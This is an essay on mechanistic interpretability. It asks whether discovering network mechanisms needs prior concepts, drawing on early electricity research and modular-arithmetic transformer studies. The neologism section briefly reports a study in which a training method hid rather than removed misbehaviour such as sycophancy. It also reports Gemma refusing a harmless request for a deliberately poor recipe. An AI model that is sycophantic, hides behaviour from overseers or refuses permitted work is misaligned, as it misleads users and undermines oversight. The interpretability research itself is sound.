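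Dufay made his breakthrough when he brought a third electrified object up to the floating leaf. A piece of glass repelled the leaf, but a piece of copal, a resin, attracted it. He wrote that this disconcerted him enormously. He then tested many more materials and found that they fell into two groups. He therefore proposed that there are two kinds of electricity, one typical of glass and one of resin, and that objects with the same kind repel each other while objects with different kinds attract. This explained all his results and those of other experimenters. *A History of Science* quotes his remark that chance had thrown the new principle "in my way."

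Dufay distinguished two electricities without a theory of what electricity is. Within six years an influential textbook presented them as a fact of experience. Benjamin Franklin later explained them as a surplus or shortage of a single fluid, and others preferred two fluids, but both sides kept Dufay's distinction. His work is a clear counterexample to the claim that a discoverer must always have the specific concept beforehand.

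It is less clear how many mechanisms in neural networks resemble Dufay's problem. He already had the concepts of attraction, repulsion and electrification by contact, so he only needed to divide one familiar category in two. His gold leaf moved either towards an object or away from it, depending on a single condition, the material. Someone who varies conditions patiently has a good chance of finding a pattern like that. The hash table in Benson-Tilsen's parable is harder to find this way, because no single change to the alien computer's data would divide its memory into two clear groups.

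Steinle's main case is also less reassuring, because careful looking produced new concepts but the observations did not determine which ones. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted discovered that an electric current affects a compass needle. Other researchers could easily repeat the experiment but struggled to describe it, because the needle's movement did not fit the ideas of attraction and repulsion. They sometimes needed half a page to say where they had put a battery, a wire and a compass. Within about a year and a half, André-Marie Ampère in Paris and Michael Faraday in London had each developed a set of concepts that worked. Ampère described forces acting at a distance between tiny elements of current, while Faraday described lines of force. Their frameworks were incompatible, and most of Faraday's contemporaries found his nearly unintelligible until James Clerk Maxwell began to put it into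 mathematics in the 1850s.

### Tools that flag structure without naming it

Dufay could watch a piece of gold leaf, but a researcher studying millions of activations needs mathematical tools to notice anything. Several of these tools require no guess about what any structure they find means.

Clustering is the simplest method. A clustering program uses a measure of distance to sort points into groups whose members lie close together. Applied to a network's activations, it might find five tight groups of inputs, and the researcher can then look for what the members of each group have in common.

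Singular value decomposition works on a table of numbers, such as a matrix of weights. It writes the table *M* as a sum of simpler ones:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each simple table is made by multiplying a list of numbers for the rows, *u*, by a list for the columns, *v*, and the singular value σ gives its strength. The *u* lists are all at right angles to one another, and so are the *v* lists. If only a few strengths are large, the full table has a short description.

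Suppose a table has eight rows and eight columns, numbered from 0 to 7, and the entry in row *a* and column *b* is cos(2π·3(*a* + *b*)/8). The 64 entries look irregular, but the table can be built from two simple ones because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Its singular value decomposition gives two singular values of 4 and six of 0, whereas a table of random numbers would almost certainly have eight nonzero singular values. An observer who knows no trigonometry can therefore tell that the table has structure. If the observer plots a point for each row, using the first two left singular vectors, *u*₁ and *u*₂, as coordinates, the eight points lie evenly spaced on a circle.

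Adding a second wave of equal strength, cos(2π(*a* + *b*)/8), gives the table four singular values of 4. When singular values are equal, the program can mix the lists that belong to them. In the first table this could only turn the circle or flip it over, but now it can blend the two waves, so a plot of any two lists may show no circle. The observer still knows that four patterns are enough to build the table, but has to find the right four.

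Sharkey and colleagues explain that singular value decomposition also cannot find more directions than the activations have dimensions, so 512 neurons give at most 512 directions. Many researchers think that networks store more features than that, which is possible if each feature is rarely active. Researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network trained to reproduce another network's activations from a much longer list of numbers. Almost all of these numbers are zero at any one time. Each number stands for a candidate feature, which the autoencoder does not label.

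All of these tools depend on assumptions. A clustering program set to find four groups among the eight points on the circle will produce four, even though the circle contains no groups. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main example is the sparse autoencoder, whose use depends on the assumption that features are rarely active and combine by addition. Some versions also require the assumption that a feature is not usually important while it is weakly active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can separate the underlying factors in data without some assumption about the data's structure.

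This reply is correct, but it shows only that an observer needs some concepts. "Features are rarely active" is a much weaker assumption than "this network uses waves", and decomposing the first table reveals a circle even to someone who has never heard of a cosine. The assumptions matter most when they are false. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In the models where researchers examined the error, part of it was systematic, so the tool was missing structure and not just random noise. In another experiment, autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. Researchers can at least measure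 such shortfalls, and so learn that something is missing without knowing what it is.

Noticing more is not enough. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) compared ten configurations of AI agents on 20 research tasks that used sparse autoencoders. The agents came close to an expert reference at telling concepts apart in a model's activations, but fell well short of it at using those concepts to steer the model's behaviour. Their success depended on testing hypotheses rigorously and devising informative counterexamples, not on how much they explored.

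### Starting from the component or from the role

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering from concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers take a component of the network and ask what role it plays. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a role, such as detecting falsehoods, and look for a component that fills it.

Researchers can't search for a role they haven't thought of. But if they start with a component, they can at least see that it is active on certain inputs and that removing it changes the output, however long they remain puzzled by what it does.

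Sharkey and colleagues think reverse engineering is necessary because networks often solve problems in ways people would not expect. Some image classifiers, for instance, identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who looks for a fish detector may well find a component that predicts fish accurately and stop there. One who starts with the same component and collects the images that activate it most is more likely to notice the fingers. But someone still has to spot what the images have in common and put it into words, so the approach only postpones the need for a concept.

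### Searching for a concept by its shape

Researchers can search for something that fills a role without knowing exactly what it will be. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a group of six researchers, proposes writing down how a concept should relate to itself and to other concepts, then looking in the network for anything that satisfies those relations. Philosophers use a similar method to define new scientific terms. Given the statements "electrons have charge" and "electrons cause lightning", they take "electron" and "charge" to mean whatever makes as many of the statements as possible true.

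The main example is *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt, who looked for a language model's representation of truth. They did not tell their program which statements were true. Instead, they relied on two conditions. If a statement has a score *p* between 0 and 1 and its negation has a score *q*, the two should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The program adjusts a simple function of the model's activations to make the following quantity as small as possible over many pairs:

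$$L = (1 - p - q)^2 + \min(p, q)^2$$

The second term is there because a function that always answered 0.5 would satisfy the first one perfectly.

| Score of the statement, *p* | Score of its negation, *q* | First term | Second term | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search found a function whose scores agreed fairly well with the truth, even though the program had no labels and only very few conditions describing what to look for. Hänni suggests that if so few conditions are enough to locate a concept, the concept must be a natural one for the model.

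But as the last two rows show, the conditions cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, because swapping the two scores leaves *L* unchanged. Functions that don't track truth can also satisfy them. Burns and colleagues used pairs such as "Is Paris the capital of France? Yes" and the same question with "No", and Hänni notes that a function that only detects whether the text ends in "Yes" satisfies both conditions perfectly. Before the search, Burns and colleagues tried to remove this solution by subtracting from each text's activations the average for all texts with the same ending.

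Many other functions would also get a perfect score on every pair without tracking truth. One could assign 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the opposite whenever it does not. Any other property of the question would work as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). In their experiments, this method and others like it tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, which was not always the model's knowledge.

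Hänni had explained that if a researcher sets too many conditions, they may describe something the model does not contain, and if there are too few, something other than the intended concept will also meet them. The search works only if the concept is roughly the most natural thing in the model that meets the conditions. Hänni's group also suggested looking for the value that a model assigns to outcomes, using the rule that a gamble is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. As they point out, the expected value of any quantity obeys this rule, whether or not the model assigns value to that quantity. When they published the framework, they had not yet run the new experiments it suggested.

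Searching by shape therefore needs less than a finished definition but more than a vague idea. Its assumptions are at least explicit, so critics could work out exactly what else would satisfy them. Burns and colleagues could also check their results, because people already knew which of the statements were true. Without that knowledge, a researcher might find a feature of the right shape and have no easy way to tell that it was the wrong one.

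### Making new words

Hewitt and colleagues want to coin words for machine concepts that people lack. They concede that a long description in ordinary words might capture any one of these concepts. But a single word is easier to use in conversation, just as saying "house" is easier than describing one each time, and it can combine with other words, as in "houseboat". A new word may also guard against wishful thinking. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. An unfamiliar name would have reminded readers that the network's concept probably differs from the human one.

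To teach a model a new word, they give the word its own embedding and place it in ordinary prompts, each paired with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusts only this embedding until the model is more likely to produce the preferred kind of response, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

The first word concerned length. Hewitt and colleagues took general instructions and added a request for a response of between 400 and 600 words, or between 600 and 1,000, using the new word where plain English would have "ensure". The preferred responses had the right length, unlike the rejected ones. On the test instructions, Google's Gemma model never met these limits when the request was in plain English, but it met them much more often with the new word.

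A second new word stood for diversity. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, looked at up to four of its earlier responses to an instruction and wrote a different one. The new response became the preferred one, and the previous response became the rejected one. As a test, Gemma had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of hitting a given target within 10 guesses and more than 99% within 40. Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so its average chance was about 20% even after 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied and raised this chance sharply.

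In both experiments, people taught the model a concept they already had. The word for Gemma's own notion of a good response instead took its meaning from the model, because Gemma's ratings determined which responses counted as preferred. When Hewitt and colleagues used the word to ask for extremely good responses, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The gap is modest, but Gemma refused the opposite request for a tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often the responses it rated lowest. The new word thus captured something about the model's standards that its trainers had not put into words.

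In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples, although the word for long texts closed only 36%. When they asked Gemma what each word meant and put its explanation in the prompt in place of the word, the explanations closed 83% of the gap on average. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models evidently associate "lack" with brevity, which an English speaker would be unlikely to guess.

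Later work has put learned words to other uses. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains embeddings from written definitions alone, so somebody must already have a definition. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, taught models a new word for an unwanted behaviour, used it to label bad examples in further training, and removed it before deployment so that users could not type it. This made several kinds of misbehaviour much harder to elicit, but failed for sycophancy and harassment. They concluded that the method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. People can evidently use a word to control a behaviour without learning how the model produces it.

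The reply that new labels carry assumptions is stronger here than it was against the general tools. A learned word means whatever separates the preferred examples from the rejected ones, so if the short answers in the training data were also blunt, the word might mean either "short" or "blunt". Someone must also choose what to contrast. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes the general point that someone must supply the basic terms for writing a solution before anyone can search for it.

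Still, a person can sort examples without understanding what distinguishes them. Gemma's ratings sorted examples for its notion of a good response, much as the movement of the gold leaf did for Dufay. A new word can then name something that people have noticed but not yet recognised. So far, though, the words in these experiments have stood for kinds of output, such as short or varied answers, rather than the steps a network takes to compute them.

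## Modular addition: what the discoverer knew and when it mattered

The network that adds modulo 113 is one of the best understood neural networks, and both sides of the debate cite it. The published accounts let us reconstruct roughly what researchers saw, in what order, and what mathematics they needed at each point.

### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums, so it had memorised answers without learning to add. Its accuracy on the test sums stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100%, although it had seen no new examples.

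Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* recounts that a team at OpenAI discovered it by accident when someone went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. That network added numbers modulo 97. The team projected its internal representation of the numbers onto a plane and found that they formed a circle, but did not say in its paper what the network did with the circle.

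Ziming Liu and colleagues also plotted circles in 2022, using principal component analysis. This method, which is closely related to singular value decomposition, finds the directions in which a set of points varies most and involves no waves. So people had noticed the central structure with a general-purpose tool before anyone knew the algorithm. But the tool does not always work. *Grokking on modular addition* reports that in a later set of training runs, the circle does not show up in the first two components. The analysis may have blended several waves of similar strength.

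### How the network adds

The network uses a handful of frequencies. For each frequency *k*, the embedding turns the inputs *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Nanda told AXRP that this is the easy part, because the embedding needs to store each wave's values at only 113 points.

The attention heads and neurons then multiply these waves together. Multiplication is hard for a network, since its matrices can only scale numbers and add them up. Once the network has the products, it can combine them by two identities from school trigonometry:

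$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

These two numbers give the position on a circle after rotating through the angle *wa* and then through *wb*. If the total exceeds a full turn, it wraps around, as the sum does modulo 113.

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer *c* a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

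This amounts to rotating back by *wc*. If *c* is the right answer, the rotation ends where it started and the score is 1, the highest value a cosine can take. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

On a seven-hour clock, 5 + 4 = 2. With frequency 1, *w* is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The embedding gives cos(5*w*) = −0.22, sin(5*w*) = −0.97, cos(4*w*) = −0.90 and sin(4*w*) = −0.43. The angle-addition identity for cosine gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the one for sine gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 2*w*, so the rotation ends at 2 o'clock.

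| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads its nearest rivals by 0.38. Adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because the two waves both peak at the right answer and mostly differ elsewhere. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relies on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

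### From a repeating pattern to an algorithm

According to the paper's list of contributions, Tom Lieberum early on reduced the problem to a single-layer network that still grokked, and found that its internals were surprisingly periodic. Someone can notice this without Fourier analysis, by colouring a 113 by 113 grid according to how active a neuron is for each pair *a*, *b* and seeing that the colours repeat. One of the neurons that Nanda and colleagues plotted goes through 42 cycles across the grid, and one attention head goes through 35.

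The repetition gave Nanda a reason to apply the Fourier transform, the standard tool for periodic data. The transform showed which waves were present but not how the network used them to add. Nanda told AXRP that it took him a week and a half of staring at the weights to work that out, and another week or two to refine the account. He now finds the algorithm obvious for a neural network but insists that it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He had neither predicted it nor done anything to encourage the network to learn it. Some details surprised him even then. The neurons did much of the multiplication, although attention had seemed the natural place for it.

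The last step did not require advanced mathematics. For frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues took one of the combinations of neurons that the output weights use and applied the Fourier transform to it. The two largest terms were

$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Anyone who remembers the formula for the cosine of a sum will recognise this as roughly 44 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). Someone who has forgotten it can still see two products with nearly equal and opposite coefficients, and look them up. But without the Fourier transform, the same information is a table of 12,769 numbers. The transform was therefore most useful after the discoverer had noticed the repetition, when it turned that repetition into a short expression that a person could recognise.

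The tests were fairly severe. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had rated every answer equally likely.

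Having recognised the waves, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network depended on the five frequencies at each stage of training, which its accuracy didn't show. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network mostly memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the wave mechanism, while its performance on the training and test sums barely changed. Test performance jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. Someone without the concept would have concluded that little was happening during those 8,000 epochs. This supports part of the case for having the concept first, although Nanda and colleagues got the concept from the finished network, where the pattern was clear.

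A more abstract description followed the discovery. Nanda told AXRP that the algorithm turned out to have deep links to representation theory, which studies ways of writing the elements of a group as matrices so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. For clock arithmetic, the matrix for *a* can be the one that rotates the plane by *wa*:

$$R(a)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos(wa) & -\sin(wa)\\ \sin(wa) & \cos(wa)\end{pmatrix},\qquad R(a)R(b)=R(a+b)$$

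Multiplying out *R*(*a*)*R*(*b*) produces the two trigonometric identities. Nanda did not need this description to find the algorithm, but it suggested how to extend the algorithm to other groups.

### Deriving the waves from theory

A person can also arrive at the algorithm by thinking about the problem. Nanda knows of a researcher at DeepMind who came up with it independently, and he takes this as a sign that it did not depend on one person's lucky inspiration. In 2023 Andrey Gromov wrote down an explicit solution for a simpler network whose neurons square their inputs. Squaring is convenient because it produces the required products directly:

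$$(\cos(wa)+\cos(wb))^2=\cos^2(wa)+\cos^2(wb)+2\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$$

The Kempner Institute's *Where Do Features Come From?* shows that training produces waves in simple networks like this too. The weights into each neuron become periodic, with almost all their strength at one frequency. But in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that Gromov showed only that the trained weights are roughly waves of one frequency, and that proving the network follows his formula would take much more evidence.

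Explanations of why training finds waves at all came later still. Nanda noticed that a direction in the embedding that ended up representing a particular wave was already more aligned with that wave before training than he would have expected by chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a kind of lottery in which frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on their initial sizes and on how well their phases line up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticises an earlier theoretical analysis for having to assume that the Fourier basis was relevant. It tries instead to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data, and to predict before training what structures will form on other tasks. This kind of theory might have helped Nanda work out where to look had it existed in 2022, but he found the mechanism without it, so in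 this case a full formal theory was not needed in advance.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also learn modular addition using a different algorithm from Nanda's. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They called Nanda's algorithm the "clock" and found that a standard transformer used it. They then trained a second network in which attention always gave every position the same weight, so attention could not help with multiplication. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but its score for the correct answer depended on the difference *a* − *b*, which should not happen in the clock algorithm. When they isolated one circle at a time, the clock formula explained only about 75% of the variation in the network's scores.

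They called the second network's method the "pizza" algorithm. It starts by averaging the points for *a* and *b*, which gives the point halfway between them:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On the seven-hour clock, four pairs add up to 2: 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6. Their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre of the circle. The first two are on one side of the centre, at distances of 1 and 0.62, and the other two are on the opposite side, at 0.90 and 0.22. Each of the other sums has its own line, and together the lines cut the circle into equal slices. The network has to compute which line the midpoint is on.

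It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle, which makes the two ends of each line coincide. Doubling an angle doesn't require the network to multiply its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly equal to cos 2*t*, and a pair of neurons that output zero for negative inputs can compute an absolute value. The score for each answer is then

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

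This formula explained about 99% of the variation. It also predicts that the algorithm should be less reliable when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other on the circle, as 3 and 6 are on the seven-hour clock. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, which makes it hard to determine which line the midpoint is on. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in its embedding, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of *a* − *b*. It got 91.4% right with three circles, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

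The pizza algorithm uses the same mathematics as the clock, so Zhong and colleagues already had the right concepts. They needed a reason to doubt that a circle in the embedding implied a clock. A researcher who stopped after seeing the circle would have identified the waves correctly but misdescribed the computation. The remaining 25% of the variation was a sign that the clock explanation might be wrong, and anyone could have noticed it without already having the pizza algorithm in mind.

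Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention partly switched on. Those with stronger attention tended to learn the clock, and those with wider layers tended to learn the pizza. But they classed only about 34% of the one-layer networks as circular, and between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers. In the rest, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and they left those networks for future work. Liu told Quanta Magazine that in the clock and pizza cases "it just happens that it finds something we humans can interpret."

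If researchers can explain only the networks that suit their vocabulary, their published successes will make that vocabulary look more adequate than it is. The 34% may overstate the problem, though. A network counted as circular only if each of its first four principal components was almost purely a wave of one frequency, so a network made entirely of waves could fail if the analysis blended different frequencies. Some of the unexplained curves resembled Lissajous figures, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other, so at least some of these networks may also have used waves.

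### What the neurons were doing

Neither account explained how the neurons produce their results. Yip and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues ran the network on every possible input to establish that the neurons double the angle. This is practical with only 59 × 59 inputs, but it lists the results without explaining them.

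In their study of pizza networks, Yip and colleagues rewrote each pair of sine and cosine coefficients as an amplitude (the size of the wave) and a phase (how far it is shifted). This revealed patterns that had been hard to see. Nearly every neuron had one main frequency, the same in its input and output weights. The output phase was almost exactly double the input phase. Across the neurons of one frequency, the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

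These patterns make sense if the layer is estimating an area. The usual way to approximate the area under a curve is to cover it with thin rectangles and add up their areas. In the network, each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase φ determines where the rectangle stands, and the neuron's weights determine its width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

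$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

ReLU is the neurons' usual rule of replacing negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the clock algorithm's score for answer *c*, multiplied by a constant. In the main network that Yip and colleagues examined, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the exact integral.

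They also derived a limit on the error from the weights alone. The limit was loose, at 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, but low enough to show that the interpretation captures something real about the weights. They then trained 151 networks from different starting points. In two-thirds of them, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched, and most of those networks fitted the rest of the account reasonably well.

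The account also explains why, in the complete pizza network, the clock formula fits the scores better than the pizza formula does (*R*² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave in each neuron, at twice its main frequency. This wave adds to the right answer's score when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm is weakest. The total therefore looks more like a clock, even though the network mostly uses the pizza algorithm.

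Numerical integration is much older than neural networks, so here too the mathematics was available in advance. But earlier work had described this network's waves without connecting them to numerical integration, so knowing about the waves was not enough to recognise the integral. Yip and colleagues made the connection after they wrote the same Fourier coefficients in a different form, which let them see patterns in the phases.

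### Remainders that do not quite fit

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, worked in the other direction. They started with the Chinese remainder theorem and expected to find it in the network. By this theorem, if *n* is a product of factors that share no divisor other than 1, one can calculate modulo *n* by calculating modulo each factor and combining the results. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

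Each of those remainders corresponds to a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. A neuron can also pick out cosets. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six steps, so a neuron that carries it responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and all the other multiples of six. McCracken and colleagues predicted that networks adding modulo a number with several factors would use such frequencies and combine them as in the theorem.

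Their early results agreed, since the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But a network would often learn only one such frequency, along with several others that did not correspond to any exact coset. McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference in behaviour between the two sorts of neuron, so they loosened the concept of a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, a wave of frequency 11 has almost the same value at 0 and at 6 (1 and 0.996), and a slightly lower one at 12. They call a group of numbers linked in this way an approximate coset, and the overall method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and a few frequencies together identify the answer.

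The new concept is less independent of the old one than it might seem. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron that carries a single wave and outputs zero for negative inputs is active on an approximate coset. Anyone who accepts the waves must accept the cosets too. What the account adds is an explanation of why so few frequencies are enough. If a network draws *m* frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δ*m*, provided that

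$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With *n* = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. For a modulus ten times larger, six frequencies are enough for the same condition. Nanda and colleagues had found that the network used five frequencies but had no such explanation for the number. McCracken and colleagues tested the prediction on moduli of widely different sizes and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

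Parts of the mechanism remain unexplained. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, like Gromov's, learn about *n*/2 frequencies instead of a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that these networks may learn something that all researchers so far, themselves included, have missed. They also do not know how many neurons each frequency needs.

Even in networks this small, researchers who agree on the waves disagree about what counts as the algorithm, and so about how many algorithms there are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) study all the neurons that share a representation as a single object, across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that clock and pizza networks implement the same algorithm because their representations have equivalent shapes. Zhong and colleagues distinguished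 the two by the operations they require and the scores they produce. Both can be right, since two programs can sort a list by the same method using different instructions.

When Nanda made the original discovery, he already knew Fourier analysis, the standard tool for periodic data, but not the algorithm the network used. He and Lieberum noticed a repeating pattern that they had not predicted, and Nanda then spent weeks working out what it was for. It is less clear whether he needed to know Fourier analysis beforehand. The circles that OpenAI and Liu plotted suggest that someone without it would still have noticed something odd and could have asked a mathematician. But the people who solved the problem already knew Fourier analysis, so this case can't show whether anyone would have sought that help or how long it would have taken.

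## When the wrong mathematics is applied: modular multiplication and permutation groups

Everyone who explained the adding network used mathematics that suited it. Two other tasks show more about how much the choice of mathematics matters, because researchers analysed very similar networks in different terms and disagreed about what was inside. A network that multiplies seems to use every frequency when it is analysed with the Fourier transform that works for addition. Two teams studied the same design of network on the same task, combining permutations, and described different algorithms.

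### Multiplication as renamed addition

Both tasks involve groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The rule must be associative, meaning that (*ab*)*c* equals *a*(*bc*). One element, the identity, must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 6 on a seven-hour clock form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity. The numbers 1 to 6 form a group under multiplication modulo 7, with 1 as the identity. In this second group, 3 and 5 are inverses because 3 × 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Zero is excluded because nothing undoes multiplication by zero.

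Each of these six numbers is a power of 3.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to that power, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Mathematicians call 3 a generator and call each number's exponent its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, as with ordinary logarithms, except that the sum wraps around a six-hour clock because 3⁶ is 1 modulo 7. For example, the logarithms of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The number whose logarithm is 5 is also 5, and 2 × 6 = 12 is 5 modulo 7. So the multiplication table modulo 7 is the addition table of a six-hour clock with the numbers renamed. The same holds for every prime modulus *p*, with a clock of *p* − 1 hours, though the generator is not always 3.

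A network's embedding is a lookup table, so it can store the new names as easily as the old ones. The rest of the network can then multiply with the same rotations that other networks use to add.

### One wave that looks like all of them

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several kinds of arithmetic modulo 97 and took the ordinary Fourier transform of their weights. The networks trained on addition used a few frequencies, while the embeddings of those trained on multiplication contained every frequency in about equal amounts, with cosines stronger than sines. The researchers concluded that multiplication requires all the frequencies, and they did not try to write out the algorithm in full.

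A single wave can produce this result if the numbers are in the wrong order. Suppose that one column of an embedding modulo 7 alternates between 1 and −1 as the logarithm goes up. In logarithm order (the numbers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5) the column is

1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1

which is a wave of frequency 3 and nothing else. In ordinary order, with a 0 to hold the place of the number 0, the same column is

0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1

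The ordinary Fourier transform spreads the single wave in this list evenly over frequencies 1 to 6, with a size of √7, or about 2.65, at each one.

The evenness arises because, for any prime modulus, a sine and a cosine that share a frequency in logarithm order have exactly the same combined size at every non-zero frequency in ordinary order. Applying the transform for addition to a network that multiplies in this way should therefore give a nearly flat spectrum, however few waves the network uses.

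In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Huu Danh Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, with the same design and training settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. Nguyen then compared the two orders. One measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every frequency has the same strength and approaches 1 if a single frequency has nearly all the strength.

| | Ordinary order | Logarithm order |
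|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 is the alternating pattern from the example, since 56 is half of 112. All the numbers in the table come from one network with one set of weights, and Nguyen changed only the order in which the inputs were listed.

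Nguyen found similarly sparse spectra for ten prime moduli between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of training runs for 113. But this evidence concerns only what the weights and activations contain. Nguyen reports no experiment that deletes the four frequencies, or everything except them, whereas Nanda and colleagues tested their account in this way.

### Who had already thought of the logarithm

At least two teams had used the logarithm on trained networks two years before June 2026, so this is not a clear example of a missing concept.

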